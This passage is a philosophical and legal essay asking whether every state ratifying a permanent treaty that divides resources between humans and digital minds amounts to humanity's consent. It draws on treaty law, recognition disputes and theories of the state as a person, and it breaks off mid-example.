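# State Consent as a Stand-in for Individual Consent in Universal Treaties

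## What a universal treaty is and what consent does

A universal treaty is an agreement that its makers intend to bind every state and, through the states, to settle some matter for all people. Suppose every government ratified a treaty that permanently gave humans a fixed share of all resources and left the rest to minds running on computers. A nurse in Nairobi, whom nobody consulted, might ask why the treaty binds her. She did not accept it, and neither did the many people who live under governments they never elected. The natural reply is that humanity agreed to the treaty because every government did, but it is not obvious why the acts of some two hundred governments should count as the consent of any of these people.

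The strength of the reply depends largely on what "agreed" means, and defining it requires a little law and more moral philosophy.

### Treaties that almost every state has joined

The usual definitions come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how states make treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Ratification is the act by which a state establishes internationally that it consents to be bound by a treaty. A state is a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. Individual people come into these definitions only as officials. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can commit the state without any proof of authority beyond the office itself.

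A few treaties have covered the world or come very close. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls nearly 100 ozone-destroying chemicals, both have universal ratification, with 198 parties, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. At the end of April 2026, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had 196 parties and the Paris Agreement on climate change had 194, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The United States is the only country that has not ratified the children's convention; Somalia and South Sudan had both done so by the time Human Rights Watch published *America should not lag behind protecting children* (2019). These totals can include parties that are not states, such as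 the European Union, which is a party to the Paris Agreement.

Officials who work on treaties move easily from talking about states to talking about humanity. Inviting governments to the 2026 treaty-signing event, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) gave its theme as "safeguarding humanity" and named universal participation as a goal within reach. He did not claim that humanity consents when its governments ratify, but it is easy to slip into that claim, and with most existing treaties doing so matters little. The Montreal Protocol, for example, mainly requires governments to control what factories make and sell, and not many people feel that they personally should have had a say over refrigerants. The nurse's treaty, however, disposes of something she might reasonably think is partly hers.

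### What consent does between individuals

A patient's consent allows a surgeon to make an incision that would otherwise be an assault. Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, remarked on how strange it is that a person can, by an act of will alone, remove a barrier to what others may do or put up a new one.

*The Legitimacy of International Law* (van Rooyen, 2019), a doctoral thesis on state consent, describes consent as a transaction in rights. When person A consents, A gives person B a right to do something that B previously had no right to do, and takes on an obligation to let B do it. If B already had the right, A's consent was unnecessary. A can also give only rights that A holds. So the nurse can give up her own claim to a share of the world's resources, if she has one, but not her neighbour's. Her consent removes only her own complaint about the bargain, and does not show that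 the bargain was wise or that others have no complaint.

Someone who wants to give up the neighbour's claim therefore needs a mandate, which is authority to decide for another person. That authority must come from the person or from a procedure that binds them. For example, a power of attorney gives a patient's sister a mandate to approve the surgery, but knowing exactly what the patient would want does not.

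Philosophers disagree about why consent matters. On one account, which van Rooyen illustrates with the work of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, requiring consent protects people from abuse, manipulation and comparable harms. On the other, it protects their autonomy, meaning here their freedom from constraints that others impose against their will. A treaty that leaves the nurse much better off might not need her consent if the only purpose of consent is to prevent harm, but it has still made a decision for her, which matters if the purpose is to protect autonomy. Van Rooyen favours the autonomy account because the harm account lets outsiders overrule a person whenever they think they know better, and consent is meant to prevent that paternalism. He also grants that the two values are less opposed than they look, because people would hardly value making their own choices if those choices regularly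 made them worse off.

Consent must meet certain conditions to have this power. Van Rooyen recognises only two general conditions, that consent be voluntary and informed, and argues that other proposed conditions reduce to these. For judging treaties, it helps to spell these out as five requirements, since an agreement can meet some and fail others.

One condition of consent is competence. The person must be able to form and act on desires that are really their own, which is why young children and heavily drugged adults cannot consent to a contract of employment. No treaty could have the literal consent of every human being, because a large part of humanity is too young to give it.

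Consent also requires information, so it fails if someone has deceived the person or withheld a crucial fact. It does not fail merely because the person dislikes part of what they agreed to. A patient who knows that surgery will leave a scar and goes ahead has consented to the scar. How much a person must know is disputed, especially when the subject is a technology that does not exist yet.

Being free from duress is separate from being informed. In van Rooyen's example, a man who hands his wallet to a robber with a gun fully understands what he is doing, but his consent is still worthless. Coercion clearly makes a choice involuntary, and some theorists hold that heavy social pressure or the lack of any reasonable alternative does too.

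Consent also needs a definite scope. A person who signs a blank sheet has not agreed to whatever somebody later writes on it. Van Rooyen treats open-ended agreements as a problem of information, since the signer cannot know what they are agreeing to. That seems right but incomplete. Scope should be a separate condition, because a permanent agreement about all resources would cover things nobody has yet discovered, and more disclosure at signing would not solve that problem.

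Finally, the person must be able to refuse without severe hardship, and the refusal must have some effect. Many attempts to infer consent from silence fail this condition. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who live in a state's territory tacitly consent to its laws. Van Rooyen, following the philosopher Keith Hyams, replies that this assumes what it needs to prove. Staying can count as consent only if the state had a right to demand that people either accept its laws or leave, and it is far from clear that a state has that right over people born there, as most residents are. If it does not, and leaving is ruinously expensive, then treating residence as consent is closer to coercion. Locke's argument is weaker still for a universal treaty. Someone who dislikes one country's laws can at least in principle move to another, but moving doesn't help someone who dislikes a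 treaty that every state has ratified.

### Three meanings of "humanity agreed"

Taken literally, the sentence means that each person consented. There were only about two hundred acts of ratification, so on this reading the nurse's objection succeeds unless each of the world's eight billion people had earlier authorised a government to consent on their behalf. A single competent adult who refused, and who had authorised nobody to accept, would make the claim false.

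A defender of the treaty may be making a weaker claim, that a fair procedure binds each person. People who voted for the losing side in an election do not consent to the winner, yet most of them think that the result binds them, and they are usually right. Dissent therefore does not refute the claim, but a defect in the procedure would. The procedure might have given the nurse no say, given some people's interests no weight, or never been a procedure for settling questions of this kind. For example, an electorate that chooses a government for five years has not obviously chosen it to settle the ownership of the solar system.

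Or the defender may mean that the agreement is good enough that people should accept it. The Montreal Protocol is a strong candidate. UNEP reports that it has led to the phase-out of 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that full implementation will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States alone, among people born between 1890 and 2100. Preventing skin cancer is a reason to accept the treaty, and it would be just as good a reason if no government had ever asked its citizens. This defence therefore depends only on the treaty's terms, and not on whether anyone, including the nurse and her government, agreed to them.

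The claims are logically independent. People can consent to a bad bargain, a fair vote can produce one, and a dictator can impose arrangements that everybody has good reason to welcome. I suspect that much of the appeal of "humanity agreed" comes from confusing them, so that an argument about procedure or good terms seems to carry the moral force of personal consent.

The word "legitimacy" is similarly ambiguous. Normative legitimacy is the right to make rules and seek compliance with them, and sociological legitimacy is the widespread belief that someone has that right. Van Rooyen, who calls the two senses prescriptive and descriptive, notes that before the Enlightenment almost everyone in Europe accepted that kings ruled by the will of God. Those kings had sociological legitimacy, but whether they had the right to rule is a separate question. In the same way, a treaty signed by every government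 might well persuade most people that it bound them. An opinion poll could confirm that they believed this, but it would not show whether the treaty did bind them, so it would not answer the nurse.

Van Rooyen holds that an institution's normative legitimacy depends on how it makes its rules, not on what they contain, because legitimacy is meant to give people a reason to comply even when they disagree. On this view, good terms may be an excellent reason to go along with a treaty, but they cannot make it legitimate. He concludes that state consent is not enough either, unless the individuals within the state have authorised it, arguably through democratic deliberation. This is a version of the fair-procedure claim. Other theorists build a minimum standard of content into legitimacy itself, so they give the quality of the terms more weight.

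### Digital minds and the model treaty

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests might matter morally for its own sake. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what would happen if such minds had much stronger claims to resources than humans do. They defined a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. It need not have a higher moral status than a human. They called a being that does a "super-patient."

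This could come about in several ways. Software is quick to copy, may run much faster than a brain, and needs no food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If each month of life counts equally, those 120 months make a powerful case for giving the energy to the machines. The same problem could arise without a strict policy of maximising well-being. If governments paid everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualified and multiplied, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Humans might therefore want to secure a share of future wealth in advance. Digital minds could create so much wealth that even a tiny share (0.01% in one of the policies that Shulman and Bostrom compare) might leave humans very well off.

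The likelihood of any of this is uncertain. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle, and a 20% chance that they would be created by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think the subject is important, so the figures should be discounted somewhat.

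Most respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind. However, the survey question covered only individual minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, while Shulman and Bostrom's definition also includes minds of ordinary capacity that are very cheap to run. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years, so the number of digital minds could by itself produce the conflict over resources.

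The model treaty, a hypothetical agreement meant to head off that conflict, has three clauses:

1. Humans collectively hold a fixed share of all resources, and digital minds hold the rest.
2. The division is permanent: no state may withdraw, and no later decision may alter the shares.
3. The treaty enters into force only when every state has ratified it.

The second clause departs furthest from ordinary practice. The UN climate convention of 1992 has 198 parties, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page, and any of them can leave on a year's notice. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, as the United Nations (2026) recorded. It was the first country to announce that it wanted to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision. Under the model treaty, neither a government that regretted joining nor its successor could leave, so whatever authority the ratifying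 governments had would need to extend to people who are not yet alive.

The third clause is assumed to be satisfied, so every state ratifies and the problem of what to do about a state that refuses does not arise. This is generous to the treaty's defender, since some governments might well refuse, but it gives the reply to the nurse its best chance. The only remaining question is whether the consent of all states can substitute for hers.

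## How a government's ratification binds a state

The state consent that might replace the nurse's consists, in practice, of a few signed papers. International law has fairly exact rules about who must sign them, when the signatures take effect, and how much other governments may assume about the people who signed.

### One treaty, from draft to obligation

The High Seas Treaty, or BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), is a useful example because, like the model treaty, it deals with things no single state owns. It applies to over two thirds of the ocean, according to the United Nations' *Marine Biodiversity Treaty to Enter into Force in January 2026*.

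Each government first had to send someone to negotiate. Under the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a person can represent a state by producing "full powers", a document that names them as its representative. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can grant these powers using a short United Nations form, the *Model Instrument of Full Powers*, but does not need them to represent the state. A delegate whom a state has accredited to a conference can adopt a text at that conference without full powers, but cannot bind the state to it. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

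Adoption settles a treaty's wording and, at an international conference, requires two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that loses the vote can still stay out of the treaty. When governments adopted the BBNJ Agreement on 19 June 2023, none of them became obliged to join it. The adoption followed nearly two decades of talks, according to *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

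States could then sign the agreement until 20 September 2025. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so. Where ratification must follow, as here, signing only obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime, unless it has made clear that it will not join.

A government binds its state to a treaty with other states through a signed document, the instrument of ratification. The government may first need approval from parliament or in a referendum, but that approval does not itself bind the state towards other states. In the *Model Instrument of Ratification, Acceptance or Approval*, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister declares that the government has considered the treaty and ratifies it. The UN Secretary-General, who receives these documents for many worldwide treaties, requires one of those three signatures, according to the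 United Nations' *Procedural Information Letter from the Legal Counsel* (2025). None of the requirements in the letter concerns a vote in parliament or the views of the public.

Palau deposited the first ratification of the BBNJ Agreement on 22 January 2024, according to IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026*. The sixtieth followed in September 2025, and the agreement entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. By then it had 83 parties and 145 signatories, so at least 62 signatories had not ratified and were not bound by its terms. A treaty that has no rule about when it enters into force requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. The model treaty is stricter and requires the consent of every state in the world.

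Unless the treaty forbids it, a state can ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes some provision for that state. The model treaty would have to forbid reservations. Otherwise, even if every state ratified it, their governments might have accepted slightly different terms.

Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith, normally throughout its territory, and cannot use its own laws to excuse a failure to do so. The model treaty can therefore affect the nurse through Kenya's duty to carry it out. It could also affect her directly, because Kenya's constitution makes any treaty that Kenya ratifies part of Kenyan law, although no step in the international procedure required anyone to ask her.

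When Kenya ratifies a treaty, other governments, such as Norway's, may assume that the president who signed it speaks for Kenya. They need not find out whether parliament debated the text or whether newspapers were free to criticise it. Without some assumption of this kind, treaties would be almost unusable, because every government would have to examine the domestic politics of all the others.

### When a state can disown its consent

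The Vienna Convention lists several defects that can invalidate a state's consent, and some closely resemble those that invalidate a person's. The United Nations counts only 119 states as parties to the Convention, but courts apply many of its rules to other states as customary international law.

Article 46 covers cases where a government ratifies a treaty in breach of its own state's law on making treaties, for instance by skipping a vote the constitution requires. The ratification normally stands, and the state can invalidate it only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. A breach is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and according to normal practice.

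Nigeria tried to use this exception against Cameroon. In 1975 the two heads of state had signed a declaration on their maritime boundary, and Nigeria later argued that its constitution had required approval by the Supreme Military Council, the officers then ruling the country. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002. It accepted that rules about who may sign treaties are fundamental, but held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has properly publicised it. States have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutions. The Court's decision did not depend on the fact that the Council was unelected.

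Articles 49 to 52 cover deceit, bribery and force:

| Article | Defect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Another negotiating state deceived the state into joining | The state may disown its consent |
| 50 | Another negotiating state corrupted the representative, directly or indirectly | The state may disown its consent |
| 51 | Acts or threats against the representative personally produced the consent | The consent has no legal effect |
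| 52 | The threat or use of force, contrary to the UN Charter, produced the treaty | The treaty is void |

As with the surgeon's patient, fraud deprives a state of information, and force deprives it of a free choice. Under Article 48 a state may also plead error if it was mistaken about a fact that formed an essential basis of its consent. But the rule on force is narrower than most moral accounts of duress. Some governments at the 1969 conference wanted it to cover economic pressure, but the conference left that out of the article and condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.

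In all of the Vienna Convention's rules on invalid consent, the injured party is the state, and for fraud and corruption the wrongdoer must be another negotiating state. A government that lies to its own citizens about what a treaty contains does not commit fraud under Article 49. If it imprisons everyone who marches against ratification, that is not coercion under Article 51 or 52, because nobody has threatened the representative or attacked the state. None of the rules makes validity depend on an election or on public agreement, so a government that took power in a coup can plead the same defects as one that won a fair election.

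Article 53 comes closest to protecting the population. It makes a treaty void if its terms conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the prohibition of genocide. Many lawyers count the self-determination of peoples among these norms, so someone could argue that a treaty permanently disposing of a people's resources is void. But that objection would be to the treaty's terms, and would apply equally to a treaty made only by democracies.

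### Which government counts

The Convention identifies a state's representatives mainly by their offices, but it does not settle which of two rival presidents holds the office. Lawyers have traditionally applied a test of effective control, under which the government that actually rules the territory speaks for the state, however it came to power.

The classic authority is the Tinoco arbitration, which the UN's reports list as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's minister of war, seized power in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919, when he left the country. Several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, never recognised him. In 1920 Costa Rica's restored government passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled his government's contracts. Britain complained on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada and a British oil company,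 and the two states asked William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, to decide.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco had taken power in violation of the constitution and so had never led a real government. It also argued that Britain could not rely on the acts of a government it had refused to recognise. Taft disagreed on both points. According to Casebriefs' summary, he held that a government that has established itself and kept up a peaceful administration does not have to conform to the previous constitution. Other states' refusal to recognise it does not change that. Non-recognition can be evidence that a government lacks control, but it is poor evidence if other states refused because they disapproved of how the ruler had come to power.

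Britain won this argument but lost both claims. The bank had paid out money in the last weeks of the regime, when Tinoco's support had collapsed, knowing that he wanted it for himself and his brother. Cancelling those transactions was not an international wrong, according to the case digest in Probe International's *Great Britain v. Costa Rica* (1988). The oil concession failed because Tinoco's government had granted it without following his own constitution. Effective control therefore does not make everything a ruler does an act of the state. But both limits depended on what the ruler and the companies had done, and neither required Taft to find out whether Costa Ricans had wanted Tinoco in office.

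The dispute concerned contracts with companies, but a state's treaty obligations also survive a change of government. Myanmar, then called Burma, ratified the Genocide Convention in 1956. It has been through three military coups since, but it is no defence that the officials who ratified the convention are long gone. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had breached the convention by committing genocide against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). The court voted nine to six and has yet to set reparations, according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026).

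The Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021, have banned girls from secondary school. Their critics object that this and much else they have done violates treaties Afghanistan had already joined. *A System Working* (Just Security, 2026), by a diplomat who still runs Afghanistan's Geneva mission on behalf of the state and in opposition to the Taliban, makes this argument and adds that the treaties bind Afghanistan whoever governs it. One of them is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Afghanistan joined in 1983 under a Soviet-backed government that had not won a free election. If only elected governments could bind a state, the Taliban could reply that the covenant had never bound Afghanistan.

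### Why states keep the rule, and an objection

The most obvious benefit of the rule is continuity. If treaties lapsed with the governments that made them, a general could cancel a border agreement or a debt by staging a coup, and other states would be reluctant to make long-term agreements with a country that looked unstable.

Governments also need to deal with whoever can carry out a treaty. A treaty on refrigerants requires somebody to inspect factories and stop smuggling, which an exiled cabinet cannot do even if it won the last election. And if outsiders had to judge whether a foreign government was properly elected, powerful states would probably do much of the judging, in their own interests. The preamble to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties refers to cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems".

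Convenience and peace are good reasons to treat a ruler's signature as binding on the state, but they do not show that the ruler has a mandate from the population. Whether he could have one is a separate moral question.

Some writers think the rule already takes the people into account. Wilson (2016), in *"People Power" and the Problem of Sovereignty in International Law*, criticizes lawyers for treating the state as having a will separate from that of its citizens, and so giving a military dictatorship the same standing as a democracy. She argues that sovereignty rests on the cooperation and submission by which a population acquiesces in a particular arrangement of power. A ruler needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and loses power if enough of them stop cooperating. When a mass nonviolent movement withdraws this acquiescence, she argues, the withdrawal should have consequences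 in international law.

The Tinoco award provides some support for this. Taft described a government that ruled peacefully "with the acquiescence of the people". But he seems to have used acquiescence as evidence that Tinoco was really in control, whereas Wilson treats it as the basis of the state's authority. The difference matters when people obey out of fear, because their obedience is good evidence of control but much weaker evidence that they have authorised anything.

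Wilson cites a comparison by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. These results show that rulers depend on the ruled, but nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns failed, and someone who expects to lose and go to prison may stay at home without agreeing to anything. Locke's argument from residence has the same problem. Even if Wilson's proposal became law, it would only give people a way to reject a whole government, which wouldn't show what they thought of a particular treaty.

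### People without an undisputed spokesman

In the cases discussed so far, every person has a government, good or bad, whose signature binds the state they live in. Some people have no such government, or have one whose authority to bind the state is disputed.

Stateless people are nationals of no country. The UN refugee agency counted about 4.4 million at the end of 2024, including people of undetermined nationality, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher because many governments publish no count. A treaty still affects them because it applies to the territory where they live, but they usually cannot vote there and no other government represents them. Many Rohingya are in this position. If Myanmar ratified the model treaty, the nearest thing they had to a representative would be a state that has denied most of them citizenship and has been accused at the World Court of committing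 genocide against them.

People in unrecognised or partly recognised states live under a government that most others do not treat as representing a state. Taiwan has about 23 million people, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it. But the UN has accepted Beijing's representatives as the only ones for China since 1971, so if every UN member ratified the model treaty, China would claim to have ratified it for Taiwan too. Somaliland, with perhaps 6 million people, has run its own affairs since 1991, but nearly all governments regard it as part of Somalia. The test of effective control would favour the local government in both places, but other governments mostly do not apply it in their diplomacy.

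Recognition is often a matter of degree. The State of Palestine is not a full UN member but has joined many treaties. In September 2026, the General Assembly voted 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to let it take part in that year's session, according to Gulf Times' *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation* (2026).

Sometimes two groups claim the same state's UN seat. The General Assembly's nine-member Credentials Committee examines who may sit there, and it has not always backed whoever held the capital. *The Legality of Denying a U.N. Member State's Delegation Credentials* reports that the committee turned away apartheid South Africa's delegation because it did not represent the population, and that in 2011 it gave Libya's seat to the rebels' National Transitional Council. Two current disputes concern roughly 100 million people.

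In Myanmar, a country of about 55 million people, the army overthrew an elected government in February 2021. Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun sided with the ousted leaders and has kept the country's UN seat. In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status, and it wants to replace him with a former colonel. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reports that the UN Credentials Committee deferred the matter on 2 December, which leaves him in place. In a statement published by Burma Campaign UK, civil society groups called this a public rejection of the junta leader's attempts to gain legitimacy. That is too strong, because the committee only postponed its decision. Meanwhile, the military's representatives defended Myanmar in the genocide case in The Hague, so rival representatives have spoken for the country there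 and in New York.

The Taliban control Afghanistan, a country of about 44 million people, but Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat from the fallen government, holds its UN seat. As of August 2026, the UN Credentials Committee had put off a decision on the seat every year since 2021, and only Russia had formally recognised the Taliban, according to Just Security. The seat is of little use in the meantime. The General Assembly suspended Afghanistan's vote in 2024 because the mission was short of money, and in September 2026 Afghanistan gave no speech in the Assembly for the sixth year in a row, according to *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026).

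It is unclear who could ratify the model treaty for Afghanistan. A ratification needs the signature of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister. Faiq has no functioning government behind him whose officials could sign. The Taliban have ministers, but almost no other state accepts them as Afghanistan's lawful government. Assuming that every state ratifies therefore means assuming that other governments have already decided whose signature to accept. Together, these groups contain more than 100 million people, too many to claim that everyone consented, although leaving out less than 2 per cent of humanity may seem tolerable in a fair procedure.

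### What a lawyer could tell the nurse

If every state ratified the treaty, Kenya would be bound, its next government would be bound too, and Kenya could not use its own constitution to justify breaking the treaty. None of this implies that the nurse consented. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent, but the Convention has no equivalent rule for individuals, who are not parties to treaties. Concluding that the nurse agreed requires a further premise about how Kenya's agreement becomes hers.

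## Treating states as if they were persons

That premise might be that Kenya is itself a kind of person. Newspapers report that Kenya promised or refused, and other governments complain if it breaks its word. If states can promise as individuals do, and every state has promised, it may seem that everyone has agreed. Theorists of international relations call this reasoning the domestic analogy, because it takes something true of individuals within a society and applies it to states. They also use the name for a separate argument about world government, so the two are easy to confuse.

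### Two arguments with one name

The argument about world government concerns order. Hedley Bull, who did most to popularise the term "domestic analogy", described it as the reasoning that states need a common power over them because individuals do. Bull thought this was a mistake. According to *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945* (Suganami, 1985), his main reply was that anarchy, the absence of a common government, is more tolerable among states than among individuals. States are less vulnerable than people, for example, and depend less on each other economically. This dispute does not affect the nurse's case, because even if states did need a world government, it would not follow that Kenya's government had a mandate to give up her claims.

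A possible reply appeals to promises. A person who consents freely and knowingly must do what she agreed to. On this view, a state is a moral person with a will, interests and rights of its own, so its free and informed consent binds it in the same way. The Vienna Convention's rules on fraud and force fit this account.

Lawyers have long disagreed about how far to take such comparisons. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote a doctoral thesis on *Private law analogies in international law* (1926). He found the subject so controversial that he often wondered whether it belonged in a dissertation.

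In *The range and types of the domestic analogy*, Suganami (1989) describes the domestic analogy as presumptive reasoning: domestic and international affairs are alike in several ways, so a claim that holds in the first probably holds in the second. This presumption can fail, so someone can accept that treaties resemble contracts and still doubt that the resemblance extends to the feature that matters.

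People have also drawn very different conclusions from the analogy. *The domestic analogy and world order proposals* (Suganami, 1989) covers some reformers who wanted a single world state and others who wanted to keep sovereign states but give them some of the institutions found inside a country. It describes a "legal school" that hoped for international courts, a legislature and an executive, and opponents of that school who preferred older practices between states, such as diplomacy, neutrality and even war. The analogy alone does not determine which parts of domestic life to copy. A defender of the model treaty would copy the rule that people must keep their contracts. The nurse could reach the opposite conclusion by copying another rule of domestic law, that nobody may sign a contract on another adult's behalf without authority.

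Suganami noticed a related problem in Bull's argument that anarchy is tolerable among states. Bull does not make clear whether it is tolerable to people or to states. One of his reasons is that individuals can live decently inside a state even though no government stands above it. His other reasons compare the "life" of a state with the life of a person, as if a state could also find anarchy tolerable. The claim that everyone agreed to a treaty is ambiguous in the same way, since it is true if "everyone" means all states but may be false if it means all people.

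### From Hobbes's giant to Kant's globe

Thomas Hobbes supplied much of the vocabulary for treating states as persons in the seventeenth century. He wrote that commonwealths "take on the personal qualities of men", so the natural law that governs individuals also governs nations. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (Grewal, 2016) quotes the historian Noel Malcolm, who compares Hobbes's commonwealth to a giant person. Its subjects have authorised a sovereign to act in their name, and the sovereign manages their dealings with outsiders, including decisions about war and peace.

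If Hobbes is right, a sovereign's treaty binds the subjects because each of them earlier agreed to treat the sovereign's acts as his own, not because the state is like a giant. But Hobbes counted agreement made out of fear. He thought a commonwealth had real authority over its subjects whether they founded it because they feared one another or entered it because they feared a particular conqueror. Anyone who thinks that a robber's victim has not consented to hand over his wallet should hesitate to accept that people who submit to a conqueror have consented to his rule.

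Grewal's rereading makes Hobbes still less useful to a defender of the treaty. Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign, though many theorists have assumed that his logic leads to one. Grewal argues that Hobbes thought it unnecessary, because a well-ordered commonwealth would calm its citizens' passions and have little reason to attack its neighbours. On Grewal's account, such a commonwealth also starts as a democracy. Its founders meet as equals and agree to let the majority decide, and only later may they hand power to a king. Scholars dispute how democratic Hobbes was. But if Grewal is right, even Hobbes, the classic source for the idea of the state as a giant person, traces the state's authority to an agreement among its members, and so gives no reason to skip the question of whether they agreed.

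Grewal also reports a suggestion by the historian Richard Tuck that early modern philosophers may have modelled the individual in a state of nature on the independent princes they could see threatening each other across their borders. If so, the resemblance between states and Hobbes's individuals is weak evidence that states are like people, because Hobbes's individuals were partly designed to be like states.

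In the eighteenth century, Christian Wolff and Emer de Vattel built the comparison into systematic accounts of international law. Wolff (1749) regarded nations as free individuals in a state of nature who also belonged to a kind of supreme state. Since nations could not all meet to make that state's laws, he took their will to be whatever they would agree on if they reasoned correctly. This is a claim about which terms are good, like the claim that people ought to accept the Montreal Protocol, and it does not require any nation to have actually agreed.

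Vattel (1758) rejected the supreme state but still treated the nation as a person. He argued that a nation deliberates and makes decisions in common, so it has an understanding and a will of its own and can owe duties to others. Yet Vattel, one of the main proponents of the idea that nations are moral persons, thought a nation could bind itself by a treaty without binding the people whom the treaty gave away. He held that if a state in extreme danger cedes a town to a powerful enemy, the cession is valid for the state, which can no longer claim the town. But in his view the townspeople do not have to accept their new ruler, because they joined the state for their common safety and not to be at its disposal like a herd of cattle.

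Immanuel Kant is often cited as another clear believer in the analogy, but Burles (2022), in *Kant's domestic analogy*, finds his writings ambivalent about whether states and individuals are alike. Burles argues that Kant's thought is organised more by a comparison of the law between states with cosmopolitan right, which concerns people as inhabitants of a shared globe. On this reading, Kant saw an international system of states as part of the solution to disorder, whereas the usual interpretation treats that system as the disorder to be solved. This makes Kant a poor authority for the simple claim that a state's promise is like a person's, though it does not show that he rejected state consent.

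Some of Kant's successors do not start from states at all. Pauline Kleingeld describes a cosmopolitan argument that, if all humans have equal moral standing, theorists should imagine a social contract among individuals worldwide. The nurse would herself be a party to that contract, and Kenya's signature could not simply replace hers.

### Whose rights a state's rights are

One can defend state consent without claiming that states matter for their own sake. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer based a strong rule against invading other countries on the rights of the people who live in them. He argued that people have a right to live in a historic community and to work out its institutions among themselves. A foreign army that overthrows their government interferes with that right, even if the army means well.

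Four critics thought Walzer's theory protected governments at the expense of individuals. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) quotes Richard Wasserstrom's complaint that the rights of states end up with "an exalted, primary status". Gerald Doppelt objected that the theory ranks the rights of any existing state above those of individuals, and Charles Beitz and David Luban made similar arguments. The critics asked why foreigners should respect a tyrannical government that has no moral claim to its own people's obedience. Wasserstrom added that a modern state can control its citizens without their genuine consent, so its survival does not show that they accept it. Beitz also doubted that countries were still self-contained enough to fit Walzer's picture of separate political communities.

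Walzer replied that a government can be illegitimate at home and still be entitled to have outsiders treat it as legitimate. Foreigners seldom know enough about another country's history, loyalties and quarrels to judge whether its government represents it. They should therefore presume that there is some "fit" between the people and the government. The presumption can fail, most clearly when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its own people, or when a subject nation is in revolt. Short of such cases foreigners may argue and criticise, but they may not invade. (John Rawls later extended a similar tolerance to some undemocratic but "decent" peoples.)

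To separate the issue from the horrors of war, Walzer imagined an Algeria whose revolution has produced a repressive religious dictatorship rooted deeply in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. Walzer prefers Swedish politics but is certain that the Swedes should not use it, because Algerian religion and politics have a value for Algerians that outsiders may not override.

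Many readers will agree about the chemical, even if they side with the critics about some invasions. But "fit" is much weaker than consent. Walzer says that his Algerians did not freely choose the regime and that nobody has tested its popularity democratically. He also says that the presumption is addressed to foreigners, while citizens remain free to rebel against an undemocratic government, whether or not they do. The nurse is not a foreigner to Kenya, so a rule requiring Norway to treat Kenya's government as representative does not require her to do so.

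The treaty's defender would also be using the presumption for a different purpose. Walzer relies on it to stop outsiders from imposing something on a population, whereas the defender would rely on it to let a government impose something on its own population, with the support of every other government in the world. The presumption would remain an assumption even if two hundred governments all made it about each other. Walzer himself wrote that the only global community is one "of nations, not of humanity", so his theory offers poor support for the claim that humanity agreed.

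### A treaty that floods one valley

A hypothetical treaty between two states shows more exactly where the comparison with a person fails. Upriver and Downriver are neighbours with 10 million people each. Downriver suffers from floods and droughts. Upriver could prevent both by building a dam, but the reservoir would cover a valley where 1 million of Upriver's people live.

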